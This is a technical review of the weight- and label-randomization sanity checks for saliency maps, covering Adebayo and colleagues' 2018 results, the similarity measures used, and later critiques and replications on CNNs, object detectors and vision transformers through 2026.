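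The weight randomization test has two versions. In cascading randomization, the experimenters replace the top layer's weights with random values and compute a new map. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In independent randomization, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, to isolate that layer's influence.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, one block of layers at a time. They randomized all the weights, biases and batch normalisation values in a block together, so the cascade took 17 phases. After the first phase the class scores were already meaningless, although all the features below the top layer were intact. They also ran the cascade on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale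 pictures of clothing. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

### Four measures of similarity

Two maps can be similar in several ways, so Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. They first rescaled every map to between −1 and 1. Rescaling discards the total of each map's scores, which for Integrated Gradients depends on the network's output. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to the workshop paper, therefore prints the total below each map.

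Two of the measures are rank correlations, one computed from the scores themselves and one from their absolute values. Suppose five pixels score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the trained network, and −5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 after randomization. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. When the signs are kept, the top pixel moves to the bottom, the others each move up one place, and the rank correlation is 0.

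The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two maps, here 5 pixels wide. For windows *a* and *b* it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

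The last measure compares the edges in two maps. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The result is a histogram of gradients (HOG), where a gradient is a change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not a gradient of the network. The similarity of two maps is the Pearson correlation of their histograms. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both suit natural images better than digits.

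"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" calibrated its similarity measures on 50 ImageNet images by comparing real maps with random noise. The average similarity was below 0.005 on all four measures. Two noise images also had almost no similarity to each other, with the highest value, 0.078, on HOG. Values far above these levels therefore indicate real similarity. But two maps of the same photograph may share its outlines even if they are faithful to very different networks, and the comparison with noise does not show how much similarity to expect from shared outlines.

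### Which maps changed

The tests have no numerical pass mark. Adebayo and colleagues reached the verdicts in the table by judging the curves and the pictures together. The table also includes the label test described below.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
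| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Guided backpropagation still marks most of the digit | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | The shape of the object remains, but the signs change | The shape of the digit remains, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed in any network, whichever layer Adebayo and colleagues randomized. They also tried guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network they had trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

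The paper slightly overstates its case when it describes such methods as independent of the model. Nie and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation restored the background of a photograph when the convolutional layers of VGG-16 were random, though that change is small compared with the difference between a working network and a useless one.

The result for Guided Grad-CAM is also less certain than the one for guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be blank wherever Grad-CAM is zero and should change when Grad-CAM does. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel. One corner of a photograph had a Grad-CAM value of zero but still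 appeared in the combined map. If a coding error caused this, the failing result does not apply to Guided Grad-CAM as its inventors defined it.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. In the Inception v3 maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several blocks had random weights. The new maps also resembled the old ones by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of the absolute values. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looks only at the brightness of such a map may therefore fail to notice that the network no longer works.

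The signed rank correlation does not distinguish these two methods from the gradient, and on Inception v3 the curves for all three coincide. The gradient passed because its maps also changed in appearance and on the other measures.

Grad-CAM also did not pass on every measure. Its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range, as it did for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is probably because SSIM scores two blank windows as 1, and Grad-CAM's ReLU leaves large parts of a map blank. Two maps may then differ completely in the small region that matters and still have a high average SSIM. Concluding that Grad-CAM passed therefore requires giving more weight to the other measures and to the pictures than to SSIM.

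### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test uses a comparison network that is fully trained, unlike one with random weights, but trained on the wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 8. They trained the convolutional and the fully connected network until each gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images, which large networks can do by memorising individual images. On new images, both networks were no more accurate than guessing.

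Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps of networks trained on random labels with the maps of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If a method produces the same maps for both, it cannot explain the relationship between images and labels, since the networks trained on random labels never learned it. In their example of CT scans, a map that stays the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses does not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

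The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed more than it had with random weights, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which would look plausible to a person. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input again kept the outline of the digit but changed the signs of the scores. An analyst could mistake either map for an explanation from a properly trained network.

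The random-label test is harder to interpret than the random-weight test. A network needs the pen strokes to recognise a digit, but as a NIPS reviewer pointed out, it may also need them to memorise one. Some similarity between the maps from networks trained on true and random labels could therefore be correct. The test is also narrower, because Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on small greyscale images, most of which have an empty background.

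### What multiplication by the input does

The empty background explains much of the result for Gradient × Input. On MNIST the background pixels have the value 0, so their product with any gradient is 0. For a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, one random gradient gives the products 0, 0, 0.3, −0.9 and 0, and another gives 0, 0, −0.6, 0.4 and 0. Both maps mark the third and fourth pixels, although both gradients are random.

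We can calculate how much this affects the rank correlations. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pixels is 1 and the rest is 0, and the two gradients are independent noise with equally many positive and negative values. In a large image, the rank correlation of the absolute values is then

$$\rho = \frac{1 - q}{1 - q + q^2/3}$$

If a fifth of the pixels belong to the digit, the rank correlation ignoring signs is 0.98. With signs it is 0, because the digit's positive and negative pixels change places at random. Two maps that share only the image therefore look very similar but have uncorrelated signs, which is the pattern Adebayo and colleagues found.

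"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a similar experiment, which multiplied one image by two different random vectors and compared the products. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially when many of its values were zero. Integrated Gradients has the same property because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. The effect should be weaker in photographs, where few pixels are exactly zero, and which pixels it suppresses depends on how the values are encoded.

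For a linear model $f(x) = w^T x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so random weights turn the gradient map into white noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies these weights by the image, or by its difference from the baseline, so the image remains recognisable in the map.

The paper contains a slip at this point. It gives the Integrated Gradients attribution as $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$, because it puts a factor $\alpha$ into the integral:

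$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w\alpha \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \frac{w}{2}$$

But the gradient of a linear model is $w$ at every point of the path, so the integral is $w$ and the attribution is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. This satisfies completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in output. With weights of 2 and 3, both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the output rises by 5. The correct attributions are 2 and 3, while the paper's formula gives 1 and 1.5, which add up to only half the change. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the picture and the ranking the same.

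### How a random convolution finds edges

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its resemblance to the image needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point to the architecture, because even a random convolutional network preserves a lot of information about the image. The workshop paper cites earlier work in which a simple classifier using the features of such a network had an error of only 2 per cent on MNIST.

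They analysed a network with a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels, a ReLU at every position, and an output that adds up all the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In an even area of the image, all the ReLUs tend to be in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some of them switch, and the gradient changes.

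A row of pixels and a filter with two weights illustrate this. Suppose the ReLU at position *i* receives $2x_i - x_{i+1}$, and the row changes from a dark grey of 1 to a light grey of 5. The gradient at position *i* is $2a_i - a_{i-1}$. The table shows the middle of the row.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input to the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
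| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The dark and light areas have the same gradient, and only the two pixels at the edge stand out, even though nobody trained this filter to find edges. In the experiments with this one-layer network, several methods, including the plain gradient, produced maps that looked like an edge detector's output.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many convolutional layers, but they do not prove it. The gradient passed the test on Inception v3, which indicates that the effect weakens with depth, at least for this method. Nie and colleagues' theory fits guided backpropagation better, because it explains why blocking negative signals preserves the picture in deep networks while the gradient turns into noise. In a network with one convolutional layer, a map of edges may be correct, since such a network mostly finds edges.

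### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector doesn't use a network or training data, so it would fail both randomization tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with Inception v3's saliency maps for the same photographs. By SSIM, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output, and these were also the methods that failed the randomization tests.

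In a second comparison, they multiplied an image by the output of the edge detector, which blackened everything except the edges. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps of this altered image looked much like those of the original, so these methods seem to use mostly the edges.

Nie and colleagues had compared guided backpropagation with an even simpler edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two sets of pictures looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation left out parts of the background. This again indicates that the method reflects some of the network's learned filters.

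A saliency map that resembles an edge detector's output may still be correct, because a network may well use an object's edges to recognise it. But the resemblance makes the map's appearance weaker evidence that it explains the classification. When a bird's edges stand out in a map labelled "junco", a viewer easily takes them as the reason for the classification, although an edge detector marks the same edges without classifying anything. For the same reason, Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector, the Sobel filter, as a control in their retraining test.

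### What follows from a fail and from a pass

Adebayo and colleagues describe both tests as a search for invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave a map the same. Whether an invariance is harmful depends on the purpose of the map. A developer trying to find out why a network makes mistakes needs a map that differs between a faulty network and a repaired one. Guided backpropagation can give almost the same map for both, so its failure in the tests is a good reason not to use it for debugging. It is also a good reason not to use it to find mislabelled or unusual training data, or to explain what relationship between images and labels a network has learned.

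A method that fails a test may still be useful for some purposes, as a map that depends only on the architecture could help someone study the architecture. Failing on a few networks and datasets also does not prove that the method ignores the weights of all networks, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original results.

A method can pass both tests even if its maps explain nothing. For example, a program could add up all the weights of a network and use the total to start a random number generator, which then draws the map. Any change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass. One NIPS reviewer called the tests a necessary condition, and another wrote that they can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones.

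A saliency map can be sensitive to the weights without giving its highest scores to the pixels that matter most. The gradient, for example, passed both randomization tests, but when Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by its signed values and retrained the network without the top-ranked ones, accuracy fell less than when they removed pixels at random.

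## Replies to the randomization tests and later repetitions, 2018 to 2026

The first objection to the randomization tests came in June 2018, four months before the full paper, and concerned how Adebayo and colleagues displayed and compared the maps. Later critics questioned the choice of images, the order in which the test randomizes the layers, and the similarity measures. Other researchers repeated the tests on more methods and networks, and some methods the 2018 study had not examined also failed.

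### Signs, zeros and brightness

*A Note about*, by Sundararajan and Taly, replies to the workshop paper. It defends only Integrated Gradients and uses only MNIST. It argues that the workshop paper had not shown that the method is untrustworthy, because that paper's pictures and rank correlations both used absolute values. It does not claim that the method is trustworthy.

An invented map of four pixels shows how much this can hide:

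| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 6, −4, 2 | 0, −0.06, 0.04, −0.02 |
| Total | 4 | −0.04 |
| Brightness, from absolute values scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0, 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 1, 0.67, 0.33 |

The two pictures are identical, although every score has changed sign and is a hundred times smaller. Under completeness, the sum of the scores depends on the network's output, so the scaling removes the clearest evidence that the network no longer recognises the digit.

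Sundararajan and Taly redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In the trained network, the scores marked whole strokes of a digit. As the randomization proceeded, parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative, the marked areas became disjointed, and the total scores approached zero.

The black background makes up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image, and its zero scores also inflate the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation of the absolute values for the remaining pixels of 50 images. It fell sharply once the output layer was random, but levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the input, because a pixel with a brightness of 1 usually gets a larger absolute score than one with a brightness of 0.1, whatever the gradients are. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit gave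 almost the same correlation, 0.424. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

Adebayo and colleagues later added a notice to the workshop paper saying that their October paper addresses these concerns. That paper reports correlations with and without signs, which is why its conclusion about Integrated Gradients is mixed. The disagreement about what people see remained. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and they did not test whether viewers notice the changed signs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points to the same mismatch in the October results, where some measures separated the trained network from the randomized one although the maps looked very similar. Sundararajan and Taly's objection is convincing for anyone who uses the signed scores, but it does not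 help a doctor who sees an ordinary heatmap of absolute values.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of multiplying by $x - \bar{x}$ in Integrated Gradients by removing that factor, which leaves the average gradient along the path. On an Inception network, maps of the average gradient looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, while the full method still showed the structure of the image. The SSIM for the average gradient was just under half that of the full method. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the full method kept the shape of the digit, but the average gradient did not. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare both versions. Without the factor, the method loses completeness, and the map measures sensitivity instead of contribution.

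Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying short texts as positive or negative. Both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum over that list, so positive and negative products cancel and the multiplication leaves no outline. They conclude that maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. They base this on SSIM and on how the maps look, because the rank correlation was close to zero for both kinds of data.

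### Making the classes compete for pixels

If every map contains the outline of the image, comparing maps for different classes might remove it. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) noticed that the Gradient × Input maps of a handwritten 3 showed the 3 for every class, including "5" and "7". Their method, Competitive Gradient × Input, computes a map for each class and keeps a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels become zero.

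| Pixel | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "7" | Final map for "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

In a random network no class has an advantage, so the chosen class seldom has the highest or lowest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/*k* when there are *k* classes. But the rule keeps both the highest and the lowest scores, so about 2 in *k* pixels should stay nonzero if the scores are independent and equally often positive and negative. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is still only 0.2 per cent. In Gupta and Arora's experiments with VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, randomizing any single layer made the map almost blank.

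The trained network's map survives partly because the predicted class has a much higher score than the others, often two to four times as high. In a ReLU network without biases, the pixel scores for a class add up to its class score, so the predicted class has a larger total. Gupta and Arora found that the totals also rose roughly in line with the class scores in VGG-19, which has biases. The map also survives because the scores for each class tend to be concentrated on a minority of pixels. If each class's scores fell on a fifth of the image, independently of the others, those of two classes would overlap on only 4 per cent of it.

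Competition makes a map depend on the network's output, as the test requires, but it can also delete evidence the network used. For example, a patch of feathers may raise the score of "junco" by 4 and that of "sparrow" by 5. Competition then removes the feathers from the map for "junco", even though the network relied on them when it chose that label. Gupta and Arora judged the resulting maps by eye and found their quality comparable to that of Gradient × Input.

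### Why many backward passes converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the tests to methods that replace the gradient with their own rule for the backward pass. Most of these methods failed them. The failure is easiest to explain for excitation backpropagation, which passes relevance only through positive contributions, as does a version of LRP.

Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units. Each backward step sends 80 per cent of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 20 per cent to the second, and splits the second unit's relevance 30 to 70 between the same two units. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

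| Layers passed | "Cat": shares of the two units | "Dog": shares of the two units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.450, 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.525, 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.599, 0.401 |

Each step makes the two starting vectors more alike, and no later step can separate them. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Researchers rescale the map before viewing it, so the class and the last layers have no visible influence on it.

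They used 200 images to measure the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. In one test they started the backward pass from two random vectors and compared the results at each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. Excitation backpropagation's rule, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the usual settings of LRP's rule for separate positive and negative inputs all reached at least 0.99. In another test they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class in the unchanged network. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. The weight randomization test split the methods into the same two groups.

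PatternAttribution failed even though it had passed the input invariance test and solved the two-input example with the distractor. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge, and their evidence comes from a single set of learned patterns. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation either, since blocking negative signals makes its backward pass non-linear. For that method, they cite Nie and colleagues' analysis, which agrees with their own measurements.

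DeepLIFT was the only one of the modified backward passes that did not converge. It carries positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights turn one into the other, so the two keep influencing each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the negative values prevent convergence. LRP's basic rule does not converge because in ReLU networks it amounts to Gradient × Input.

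Two existing remedies help only partly. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values at the last layer, so its maps differ between classes, but the layers below still converge. The second remedy, used by some users of LRP, applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the positive rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the resulting maps, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions, and the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, this combination still converged.

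Sixt and colleagues also found an error in the original study's code. The error kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical while the test randomized the early layers. Guided backpropagation still failed with correct code, because its maps did not change when the test randomized the later layers. But its complete insensitivity to the early layers was partly an artefact of the error, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the first convolutional layers affect its maps.

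### Photographs with only one object

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the convergence had gone unnoticed partly because images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually show a single kind of object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used the same fact to criticise the tests. If the digit is the only thing in the picture, a correct map marks the digit. A random network also responds most strongly to the digit, so its map marks the digit too. The two maps then agree even if the method describes both networks accurately.

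If a picture has four cells and a digit in the second, the trained network and the random network may both produce the map 0, 1, 0, 0. If the first cell also contains a rectangle that the trained network ignores, the trained network's map should not change, while the random network's map becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. A good saliency method can therefore show a difference between the networks only with the second picture.

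In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between the trained and random maps over several tasks, weighted by how probable each task is for the given image. They designed three kinds of task for this purpose:

- The network had to tell intact MNIST digits from digits whose lower half was missing.
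- A digit appeared with a rectangle, with an empty circle or alone. One network had to name the digit and another the added shape, and both reached an accuracy of 99 per cent.
- Two small ImageNet photographs appeared together, for instance an espresso and a baboon. Only the one from the first of two groups of classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 learned this with an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

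Yona and Greenfeld compared only the gradient and guided backpropagation. In the published examples, guided backpropagation's map of an intact digit clearly differed between the random network and the one trained to find missing halves. In the other tasks, both methods marked the object that determined the label when applied to trained networks, but marked everything when applied to random ones. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

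Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, but these do refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't contradict the result of the cascade. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, whose early filters also differ. Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found that the maps stay the same when only the later layers are random. Both results can be true if guided backpropagation shows what the convolutional filters have learned to detect but hardly reflects how the last layers use it.

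The averaged criterion is also very lenient. If a method's maps do not change on ordinary digits but change by 0.8 on the half-digit task, and the two tasks are equally likely, the average change is 0.4 and the method passes. A developer debugging a classifier of ordinary digits would still get the same map from a working network and a broken one. Yona and Greenfeld themselves think the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods, and they suggest comparing methods on one task at a time.

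### Random layers on top of trained ones

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* from two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. With ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, guided backpropagation did badly in the randomization test compared with the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. In a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat those three methods. The deletion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares in each photograph with patches from a blurred copy.

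They argue that the contradiction arises partly because the cascade starts at the top and leaves the trained layers below intact for many steps. If those lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give the lake a score near zero both before and after the randomization.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the layers above them are randomized. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and a unit above them receives random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the first unit's contribution is positive, the second unit's contribution is at least as large in only about 3 per cent of cases. With activations of 2 and 1, the figure is about 15 per cent. Binder and colleagues prove a general version for groups of activations. The output changes completely, but the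 regions that activated the trained layers most strongly still contribute most to it, and many methods give large contributions large scores. The argument concerns the size of the scores, so it applies most strongly to tests that ignore their sign.

Networks such as ResNet also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the input is 10 and the trained branch adds 2, the result is 12. If random weights changed the 2 to −1, the result would still be 9. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, LRP's maps hardly changed, but the 1,000 class scores also remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. This argument applies mainly to randomizing single layers. In the cascade, the output layer is random from the first step, and Inception v3, the largest network in the 2018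 cascade, has no skip connections of this kind.

These arguments explain why maps should keep some similarity, but not why Sixt and colleagues got almost the same map for two different classes from a network with no random weights. Five of the six researchers behind the critique had helped to invent LRP, and several versions of LRP had failed in Sixt and colleagues' study. The deletion test may also favour guided backpropagation, since blurring removes mostly edges and texture, and the method's maps consist largely of edges.

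### Similarity measures that reward noise

The other half of the explanation concerns the measure. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps, which is zero on average if the maps are independent noise. Take two windows with equal means, a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.6. Ignoring the small constants, the SSIM is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6}{1 + 1} = 0.6$$

Adding separate random noise with a variance of 1 to each window leaves the covariance at 0.6 on average but raises both variances to 2, so the SSIM falls to about 1.2/4 = 0.3. With a noise variance of 9, it falls to 0.06. The method then appears ten times as sensitive to the weights, although the noise contains no information about them.

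Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues think this explains the gradient's excellent results in this test. Noise also scores well on other measures, such as rank correlation, which is about zero for two independent noise maps. The score alone therefore cannot show whether a map responds to the weights or is merely noisy.

Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has any effect, and never to rank methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out features that the trained lower layers do not respond to, excluding whatever passes through skip connections, or randomizing from the bottom up. They admit that the first two refinements are hard to define in general, or work only for particular architectures.

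Recent studies have adopted the criticism unevenly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of this criticism and reports the rank correlation of absolute values and the similarity of edge histograms. But its reason, that the structure of the input survives the randomization, also applies to those two measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions the shortcomings and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but still interprets lower similarity as stronger dependence on the learned weights.

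### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight randomization test to three detectors trained on COCO. They tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, and scored the maps of 15 detections on six visual criteria, such as whether the map from the detector with randomized weights looked like the output of an edge detector. A higher score means more sensitivity to the weights.

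| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad changed none of the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. The comparison is uneven, because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Without them, guided backpropagation blocks no negative signals and reduces to the ordinary gradient, so its perfect score on that detector is little evidence about the method itself.

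Random weights in Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The centre of the pattern moved across the image, but SSIM remained high because the grids resembled each other. The paper says that all the methods pass the test for detectors, but it also describes Faster R-CNN as failing.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) applied the cascade to the attention layers of DeiT-small, a 12-block transformer. The paper shows with pictures that its method's maps broke down as the randomization moved through the blocks.

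Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, tested their own transformer-like classifier, which keeps the contributions of the patches separate. Its map is the sum of these contributions. After they randomized the final layer, the correlations with the original map were below 0.5, and they stayed at about the same level as more layers were randomized. These low correlations show only that the map depends on the weights, though Jeanneret and colleagues take them as a sign that it shows what the model sees.

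In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), whether the transformer's built-in map passes the randomization test depends on the measure. After full randomization, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear failure by that measure. However, the rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce. These measures can easily disagree when a map has no negative values and little contrast. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −1. Integrated Gradients had a much lower cosine similarity, 0.628.

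*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) changes the procedure by randomizing ten layers chosen at random, so the lower layers are not always left for last. It measures change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomization, so a map whose signs all reverse counts as unchanged. This brings back the problem Sundararajan and Taly described in 2018. A saliency method passes a second check if its map changes when the image's pixels are shuffled, but an edge detector would also pass.

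### Which verdicts of 2018 have held up

| Verdict of 2018 | Later evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation hardly reacts to random weights in the later layers | Sixt and colleagues and Binder and colleagues found the same on other networks | Repeated by independent work |
| The gradient's maps change | Binder and colleagues confirm low similarity but attribute much of it to noise | Repeated by independent work, but no proof of quality |
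| Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input keep the outline of the image | The signs change, and for Integrated Gradients the outline largely disappears without the multiplication | Depends on display and measure |
| Grad-CAM's maps change | Sixt and colleagues expect no convergence, because the method uses activations and ordinary gradients | Depends on the measure, since SSIM stayed high in 2018 |
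| Guided Grad-CAM's maps hardly change | The original code contained an error | Disputed |
| Guided backpropagation is unsuitable for debugging | Yona and Greenfeld got accurate maps from it on tasks with several objects | Disputed |

The result for guided backpropagation's later layers is the best supported, because Binder and colleagues reproduced it while arguing against the test. The dispute about debugging is partly about where in the network the fault lies. Guided backpropagation may reveal that a network has learned the wrong filters, but if the filters are sound and the last layers combine them wrongly, its map will probably look the same as it would without the fault.
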